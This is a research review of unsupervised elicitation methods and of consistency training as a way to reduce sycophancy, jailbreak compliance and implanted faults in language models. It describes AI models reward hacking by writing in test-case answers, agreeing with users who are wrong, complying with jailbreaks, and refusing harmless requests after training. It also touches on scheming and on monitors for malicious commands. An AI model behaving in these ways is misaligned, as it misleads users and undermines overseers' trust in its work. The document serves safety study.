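The first tests used GSM8K problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The researchers picked one of the two solutions at random and either added a cue in its favour or altered its style. The 8-billion-parameter Llama then had to judge which solution was more correct. Because the choice was random, neither change indicated which solution was correct.

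| Cue | What changed | Loss of accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The user says that a professor gave this solution's answer | More than 10 points |
| Punctuation | The solution has extra or altered punctuation, such as exclamation marks | At most 5 points |
| Tense | The solution is in the past or future tense | At most 2 points |

A loss of 10 points means that the professor's answers had a large effect. A method that is normally right 80% of the time would drop to 70% overall if it followed the professor on a third of the problems and was right about half the time on those. Professors are usually right in ordinary text, so it makes some sense to give their answers weight, and nothing in the prompt indicates that this one is guessing.

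The next dataset, LIAR, contains political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, with no artificial cue added. Each statement has one label for whether it is factually correct and another for its political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. When the model was asked whether a statement was left-wing, the methods mostly labelled by political leaning, as they should. When it was asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly all the methods still agreed more with the political labels than with the factual ones. The only exceptions were ensembles of many PCA probes.

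This result is worse for unsupervised methods than the banana test because the distraction occurs naturally and the prompt states plainly what the labels should mean. However, the researchers used only the 8-billion-parameter model, which may not have learned whether many of these statements are true. A larger model might identify the true statements more easily, but it might also identify political leaning more confidently, so using one wouldn't necessarily solve the problem.

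Civil Comments is a collection of comments from news sites, with labels for features such as toxicity and sexual explicitness. When the prompt asked which comments were sexually explicit, almost every method produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better. The exception was bootstrapped few-shot prompting, the method most similar to ICM in these tests. It had followed the wrong concept on LIAR, and there was no obvious way to predict this difference without labels.

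### When nearly every example is the same

The benchmarks in ICM's main tests contain plenty of both correct and incorrect claims. But someone who wants to find malicious code will probably have a collection in which nearly everything is harmless. If 99 of 100 programs are safe, labelling them all "safe" is 99% accurate and makes every label easy to predict, but it misses the one malicious program. Rules about contradictory claims don't help, because one program being safe doesn't imply that another is dangerous.

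Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in the GSM8K training set from 0% to 100%. They expected CCS and PCA to do worse on unbalanced sets because both methods first subtract the average activations of the "True" versions from those versions, and do the same for the "False" versions. If every solution is wrong, every "True" version is a false statement and every "False" version is a true one, so the subtraction should also remove the difference between truth and falsehood. But with only wrong solutions, the probes did as well as on a balanced set, or better. With only correct solutions they did much worse, as expected. One possible reason the two cases differ is that the model represents some wrong solutions as more wrong than others, which would leave a difference for the probe to detect.

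The test with computer commands was less encouraging. It used sequences of ten commands, mostly written by GPT-4o mini while it was either doing a system administrator's job honestly or trying to download and run dummy malware. Canavan and colleagues scored each method on how well it ranked safe sequences above malicious ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

When 99% or all of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe scored above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama, even though it was trained on statements about which number is larger. The mix of safe and malicious sequences couldn't affect it, because it never trained on the commands. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama it scored only 0.67, although CCS could reach 0.75 on that model with a balanced training set.

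*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that the scores were already low on balanced data, partly because the methods picked up on features such as length. The data also contain an accidental clue. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences, but none in the malicious ones. A method could do better than guessing by detecting the weaker model's style, so the scores may overstate how well the methods spot malware.

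### Questions with no correct answer

Some questions have no answer that a model should be confident about. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, wrong solutions low scores, and opinions scores in the middle. They measured this with

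relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / [ ½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)² ]

Var(G) and μ_G are the variance and mean of the maths scores, and Var(P) and μ_P are the variance and mean of the politics scores. If all the political opinions get the same score, halfway between the scores of correct and wrong maths solutions, the measure is 1. If the politics scores are distributed exactly like the maths scores, it is 0.5.

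Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method scored below 0.6 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama, although some ranked a correct maths solution above a wrong one more than 80% of the time. If the two averages are equal, a value of 0.6 means that the political scores are spread about 82% as widely as the maths scores, so the method's judgements about gun rights would be almost as confident as its judgements about arithmetic.

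A low value can also have another cause. CCS mostly learned to tell maths from politics, which pushed the two averages apart. The researchers acknowledge that this is partly an artefact of mixing such different material. Bootstrapped few-shot prompting did separate right from wrong solutions, but it classified all the politically liberal answers as correct.

ICM has to give each example in these tasks a definite label, so it would have the same problem. Fine-tuning on those labels would then teach the model to treat contested opinions as facts. A third label, such as "indeterminate", might help. Canavan and colleagues included one in the correctly labelled examples they used as an upper limit for prompting, but an unsupervised method would have to identify the indeterminate questions without such examples.

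### Many probes and a few easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first combined 128 or 256 probes in the hope that some would track truth. In one version, the probes vote. The method keeps a new probe's outputs as they are if they match the existing group's on more than half of the examples, and reverses them otherwise. This protects against probes whose "true" and "false" labels are swapped, but if most of the probes respond to political leaning, the group will too.

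The second remedy used correct labels from the easy number task, either to help train a CCS probe or to set the weight of each probe in an ensemble. A probe that ranked the easy statements with a score of 0.9 got about 55 times the weight of one that scored 0.5.

The remedies tested did not work reliably. Ensembles of PCA probes avoided the political distraction on LIAR but not the toxicity distraction on Civil Comments. Rescaling the probes so that each had equal influence lowered accuracy on the professor test. Cluster-Norm, a published technique for removing distracting features from the activations, made no appreciable difference on that test.

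Even if the easy labels had worked better, they would not solve the problem of the human simulator. Number comparisons can rule out a probe that responds to politics or toxicity, because neither has anything to do with which number is larger. But everyone agrees that 51 is larger than 38, so a probe for what people believe would get the easy task right and keep its full weight in the ensemble.

### An exercise in Ancient Greek

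Sometimes a model has the right knowledge, but nobody knows how to ask for it. In April 2026, a beginner in Ancient Greek found that Claude Opus 4.6 made mistakes on a fill-in-the-blank exercise from an early chapter of a textbook. He challenged people who knew no Greek to get the correct answers from the model, and later offered a $100 prize.

The mistakes were in the accents, which can change in Greek depending on the word that follows. The model adjusted some accents but not others. It seemed to have learned the rules, since it got the accents right when translating an English version of the passage back into Greek. It could also correct the exercise after several hints, but only someone who knew what was wrong could give those hints.

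The challenger received a little over 20 submissions, and none that used Opus 4.6 succeeded. People typically asked the model to check its work or to choose the best of several answers. The challenger had the impression that these attempts did worse on average than simply giving the model the exercise. For some words, the correct form never appeared among the answers, so voting could not have selected it. Comparing the exercise with a translation of the same passage might have exposed the problem, because the two would have differed on the accents.

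About a week after the challenge began, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which solved the exercise on its first attempt when it could reason before answering. A better model can therefore remove this kind of failure. But this was only one exercise, and at least one person thought it was unfair to expect changes to words outside the blanks.

### Does it matter if someone checks the labels later?

Defenders of ICM can reply that drawing out a concept and checking it are separate problems. Wen and colleagues expect people to check how the model interprets its instructions, and they don't claim that ICM guarantees the right concept. On this view, ICM succeeds if it replaces thousands of labels with far fewer checks.

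The reply works well against some of the failures above. Suppose the labels on political statements follow political leaning, which has no correlation with truth. If a fact-checker checks 20 of the statements, the chance that all 20 labels are correct is about one in a million. People could also detect the problem without knowing any facts, by comparing each label with the statement's political leaning. Farquhar and colleagues recommend similar tests, in which researchers deliberately add a distraction and see whether the method follows it.

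Such tests detect only the rival concepts that someone thinks of. The attempts at the Greek exercise failed for a similar reason, because people asked for a general check and those who didn't know Greek didn't know to ask about accents.

Having people check 20 labels works least well when the labels follow human belief instead of truth. People can check only claims they can judge, and what they believe about those claims is mostly true. All 20 labels might therefore pass whether the model was following belief or truth. Better tools would let people judge harder claims and find more cases where the two differ, but people would still miss errors on claims they couldn't judge even with the tools.

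One way round this is to use questions about events that people can't judge yet but will be able to judge later. A model that follows human belief would repeat experts' mistakes in predicting the results of next year's experiments, while a model that follows the evidence might avoid some of them. This wouldn't help with moral questions, which no later event settles, and it wouldn't help much when a mistake does its damage before anyone discovers it. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using an unsupervised method to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. If the method had learned to recognise only the crimes that people would notice, its reports would look reassuring until a crime it had missed caused a catastrophe.

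## Does training for consistency make a model's behaviour better or worse?

When a model trains on labels that follow the wrong concept, the error can spread to how it treats users. Most of the evidence about how consistency training affects behaviour comes from methods other than ICM. In the earliest work, researchers made models less sycophantic by training them to give the same answer whether or not the prompt contained a user's opinion.

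### Matching the answers

GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, argued that an oil spill reduces the nutrients available to plants when the prompt gave no hint about the answer. When the prompt favoured the opposite answer, it argued that the oil would break down and increase them. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, note that a reader would struggle to notice this because the model almost never mentions the hint. In a manual check of answers that followed a user's suggestion, the model mentioned the suggestion 4% of the time.

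In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model first answers a question with no hint in the prompt. The researchers then add a hint in favour of a randomly chosen answer and fine-tune the model to give its original reply, including the reasoning, to the altered prompt. The hinted answer must be random because if it were always wrong, the model could learn to reject whatever the user suggests. The researchers don't supply correct answers, so if the original reply was wrong, the model learns to make the same mistake with the hint as without it.

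The table shows how many percentage points more often the model picks a particular wrong answer when a cue in the prompt favours it. The control is the same model fine-tuned on its own replies to unaltered questions. Training for output matching used only the first kind of cue.

| Cue | Before training | Control | Output matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user suggests an answer | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| The user asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
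| An example in the prompt has a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| A black square marks one answer | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| The prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| The options change order | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of all eight cues not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

(For "Are you sure?" and the order of options, the figures show how often the model changes its answer.)

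Output matching reduced the effect of the trained cue, a user's opinion, by 86%, and of the other eight by 37% on average. But it evidently didn't teach the model to ignore everything irrelevant. The order of the options hardly lost any of its effect, perhaps because the prompt contains no text for the model to learn to ignore. The method couldn't train on this cue directly either, since every list of options has some order and there is no neutral version. The model's answers also varied as much as before when Chua and colleagues reworded a question.

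The training had small drawbacks. Accuracy on questions without hints fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, about the same as for the control. On tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistake, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, so the model may have become a little too likely to disregard what users write.

### Matching the activations

A model that ignores a hint might also process the rest of the prompt as if the hint weren't there. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) began by testing whether forcing a model to do this would make it resist hints more often. They recorded the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on a plain question, then copied them over its activations on the same question with a hint. The model resisted the hint 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying the activations at just one layer (one stage of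 the model's computation) raised the figure to only 65%.

Activation consistency training (ACT) teaches the model to produce such activations itself. It minimises

L = average over layers l and tokens t of ‖ h_new(l, t, altered prompt) − h_old(l, t, plain prompt) ‖²

h stands for the activations at a given layer and token, and h_old comes from the model before training. The average covers only the text that both prompts share at the end, because training on every position made the model behave erratically. Unlike output matching, this method does not use replies.

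Irpan and colleagues compared the two methods on multiple-choice questions from MMLU in which a user suggested a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model avoided that answer.

| Model | Before training | Output matching | Activation matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
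| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Output matching and activation matching were about equally effective, though Gemini had less room to improve and improved little. The two methods seem to work differently inside the model. In Gemma 3 4B, output matching made the activations on the two prompts less alike, while activation matching hardly increased the probability of the original reply.

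Training the model on its own answers also matters. When Irpan and colleagues instead trained Gemini on replies from the much weaker GPT-3.5, Gemini's accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it became more sycophantic.

The methods differed more on jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as role-play. In one test, Gemini complied with 67.8% of jailbreaks before training, 52.2% after activation matching and 2.9% after output matching. But output matching also made it refuse many harmless requests that looked suspicious. On one set of these, it answered 98.1% before training, 95.2% after activation matching and 73.1% after output matching.

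Both methods train a model to behave on an altered prompt as it does on the plain one, so they are useful only if its behaviour on the plain prompt is good. Irpan and colleagues therefore trained on a harmful request only if the model had refused it in its plain form. They warn that the training could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe.

### Starting with a faulty model

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when the model already behaves badly. Working at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, they fine-tuned seven open models, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, to have one of four faults:

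- **Reward hacking** means getting a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to write a program might simply write in the answers to the test cases.
- **Emergent misalignment** means that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model harmful on unrelated subjects. The models learned to give risky financial advice, and the test asked them things like what they would do as ruler of the world.
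- **A spurious correlation** is a pattern in the training data that doesn't hold elsewhere. In the restaurant reviews used for training, those that mentioned ambience were positive and the rest were negative. The test reversed this pattern.
- **Sycophancy** means agreeing with a user who is wrong. The models trained on about 20 problems in which the user gave a correct greatest common divisor and the model confirmed it. In the test the user gave a wrong one, such as 8 for the numbers 48 and 18 (the correct answer is 6).

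The researchers then applied seven kinds of consistency training and measured each fault again. Two were output matching and activation matching. The other five produce a reply to each prompt and fine-tune the model on it:

- The model writes three replies and keeps the one to which it gives the highest average probability per token.
- The model writes three replies using different procedures for choosing words, and a separate ranking model picks one.
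- The model answers in three formats, and its ordinary answer stays in the training set only if at least one of the other two has the same meaning.
- The model writes a draft and then an improved version.
- The model writes a reply and adds its own score out of five.

| Fault | Average rate before consistency training | Runs in which the fault decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | 72% |
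| Reward hacking | 76.1% | 63% |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | 25% |

Consistency training tended to reduce two of the faults and increase sycophancy. Reward hacking and sycophancy were about equally common to begin with, so their starting rates can't explain why training reduced one and increased the other.

Africa and Mani report 602 runs, but the runs behind these percentages add up to 682, apparently because the 602 includes only half of the runs with the two matching methods. The runs also aren't independent, because they started from only 108 faulty models, or about 27 per fault. Chance could therefore have affected the results more than the paper's statistical tests allow for.

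The average changes were often small. With the five methods that train on selected or revised replies, reward hacking fell by about 9 points in the smaller models and emergent misalignment by about 2, while sycophancy rose by about 4. The two matching methods had larger effects, cutting reward hacking by around 50 points. However, in an appendix table, MMLU accuracy is only 26% and 28% after these two methods, close to guessing among four options. It is about 52% after the other five. These figures are hard to reconcile with another table in the same appendix. If they are right, reward hacking may have fallen partly because the models could no longer do the tasks.

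### Does picking the best reply cause the change?

Several of the methods generate a few replies and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani proved a simple result about when this makes a fault more common. Let

η(s) = the probability that a reply with score s shows the fault

If η rises with the score, choosing the highest-scoring reply makes the fault more common, and choosing from more replies never makes it less common. If η falls with the score, the opposite happens. If η doesn't change with the score, the choice doesn't affect how common the fault is.

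Suppose that half of a model's replies get a high score and half get a low one, and that 60% of the high-scoring replies and 40% of the low-scoring ones agree with a mistaken user. A single reply is sycophantic 50% of the time. The highest-scoring of three replies comes from the high-scoring group 87.5% of the time, so it is sycophantic 57.5% of the time. With 16 replies, the figure is almost exactly 60%.

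When Africa and Mani estimated η from real replies, the curves were nearly flat. The rate of the fault usually varied by less than 10 points between replies with different scores. Choosing among such replies can't change the rate in the training data by more than 10 points, but some changes after training were larger. Flat curves don't completely rule out selection as the cause, because training could magnify a small difference in the chosen replies.

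A more direct test varied the number of replies from 1 to 16 and measured reward hacking in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. A single reply reduced reward hacking the most for two of the three methods, and worked nearly as well as the best setting for the third, even though it leaves nothing to choose from.

Plain self-training, used as a control, gave a similar result. The model writes one reply to each prompt, always choosing the most probable next word, and then trains on these replies. Reward hacking fell in 70% of 20 runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, so training on a model's own replies seems to be enough to weaken these faults. Africa and Mani attribute this to a difference between the training replies as a whole and what the faulty model usually writes, but they say they don't have a complete causal explanation.

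Under plain self-training, however, sycophancy fell by 0.7 points on average, which suggests that something the consistency methods add is responsible for the increase. The cleanest comparison is with the method that checks answers across formats, because both generate replies without random sampling and differ mainly in that the consistency method discards answers that don't match in either of the other formats. The change in sycophancy was 7.2 points higher with this method than with plain self-training (p = 0.042). This is weak evidence, since the researchers compared several methods and the others showed no significant difference.

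Sycophancy also increased when an independent reward model chose the replies. It fell in only 2 of 20 runs, although the average increase was just 1.5 points. Developers often use reward models to select training replies, so the problem may not be limited to methods that rely on a model's own judgement.

### Stable and brittle faults

Africa and Mani suggest that the outcome depends on how stable a fault is. Training for consistency tends to remove a fault that disappears when the wording or sampling changes, but it reinforces one that persists. For example, if a model confirmed a user's wrong answer in every format except one, where it corrected the user, discarding inconsistent answers would remove more corrections than mistakes.

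The evidence comes from comparing the replies that 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter Llama assistants gave to the same prompts. The two models' replies differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. The sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of approval and praise, while the reward hacks took many forms, such as guessing test cases or repeating a question to raise a count.

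This comparison is indirect, because it measures how much two models differ rather than how much one model's behaviour changes when its prompt changes. It also leaves out emergent misalignment. Africa and Mani describe that fault as coherent when they define it, but group it with the brittle ones after finding that consistency training reduces it. The account would be more convincing if someone measured how stable each fault is before predicting how training would affect it.

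In the 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking increased in all ten runs, by 23 points on average, while emergent misalignment decreased in all ten. Larger models may carry out reward hacks more coherently, which would make that fault stable, but the researchers didn't test this. They ran each combination of large model, fault and method only once, so the reversal may not be reliable.

### Why the sycophancy results differ

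Africa and Mani's results are compatible with the earlier successes against sycophancy, because the models behaved differently before consistency training. Most of Irpan and colleagues' models already resisted a user's wrong suggestion more often than not, and their training replies came from questions without a suggestion. Consistency training extended this good behaviour to prompts with one. Africa and Mani's models had learned to agree with wrong answers about 78% of the time, so their own replies were often sycophantic.

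This explanation works best for the methods that train on replies to users who have suggested an answer. It explains less clearly why the matching methods also tended to increase sycophancy. In the example Africa and Mani give, the plain prompt only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. It contains no suggested answer to agree with, so training the model to copy its behaviour on that prompt should have reduced sycophancy. If these methods damaged the models' abilities as much as the MMLU figures suggest, the models may have agreed with users because they could no longer work out the answer.

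Later work also fits the idea that consistency training helps when a model's ordinary behaviour is good. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that it reduced several other faults, including conditional misalignment, in which a model behaves badly only when something in the prompt triggers it. The model's behaviour without the trigger is then a good example for it to copy. In *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training*, Gautam and Shah found that output matching reduced this fault after inoculation prompting, which asks for a bad trait during training so that the model won't show it when it isn't asked to.

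The choice of method still matters. According to *two more methods for consistency training and some new ways*, output matching worked well against prompts that write the start of a harmful reply for the model, whereas methods that match internal activity either failed or suppressed harmless behaviour too. David Africa supervised all this later work, so it isn't independent of the original study.

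Post-training may also affect whether consistency training makes a model more sycophantic. With the five methods that train on selected or revised replies, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the pretrained 8-billion-parameter Llama but fell by 0.2 points in the assistant version of the same model. Africa and Mani conclude that reinforcement learning from human feedback protects against the increase, and recommend dealing with sycophancy before any consistency training.

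The contrast comes from a single pair of models, though. Across all five smaller models, the average increase was about 4 points, as we would expect if one model rose by 19.8 points and the other four didn't change on average. Two of those four also appear to be pretrained models, so the large increase may be specific to Llama.

### Applying the results to ICM

Nobody knows whether implanted faults respond to training like faults that arise by themselves. Africa and Mani's sycophantic models learned the habit from about 20 arithmetic problems, while a commercial assistant might acquire it gradually from millions of human ratings. The researchers also didn't test scheming, in which a model hides its real aims. They expect scheming to be a stable fault, which would mean consistency training could strengthen it.

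ICM was not one of the seven methods, so any conclusion about it is an inference. There is some reason to worry that it would encourage flattery. If a pretrained model regularly judged the more flattering of two replies to be better, ICM would tend to keep those judgements, and a reward model trained on them would train an assistant to flatter.

However, ICM trains on judgements, while most of the methods in this study train on a model's own replies. A model that flatters users in conversation may still recognise the flattering reply as the worse one when it compares two. The assistant that Wen and colleagues trained on ICM's labels scored better on safety than the one trained on human labels, although an overall safety score could miss sycophancy. A direct test would be to make a pretrained model sycophantic, label pairs of replies by applying ICM to that model, and check whether an assistant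 trained on those labels agrees with mistaken users more often than one trained on human labels.
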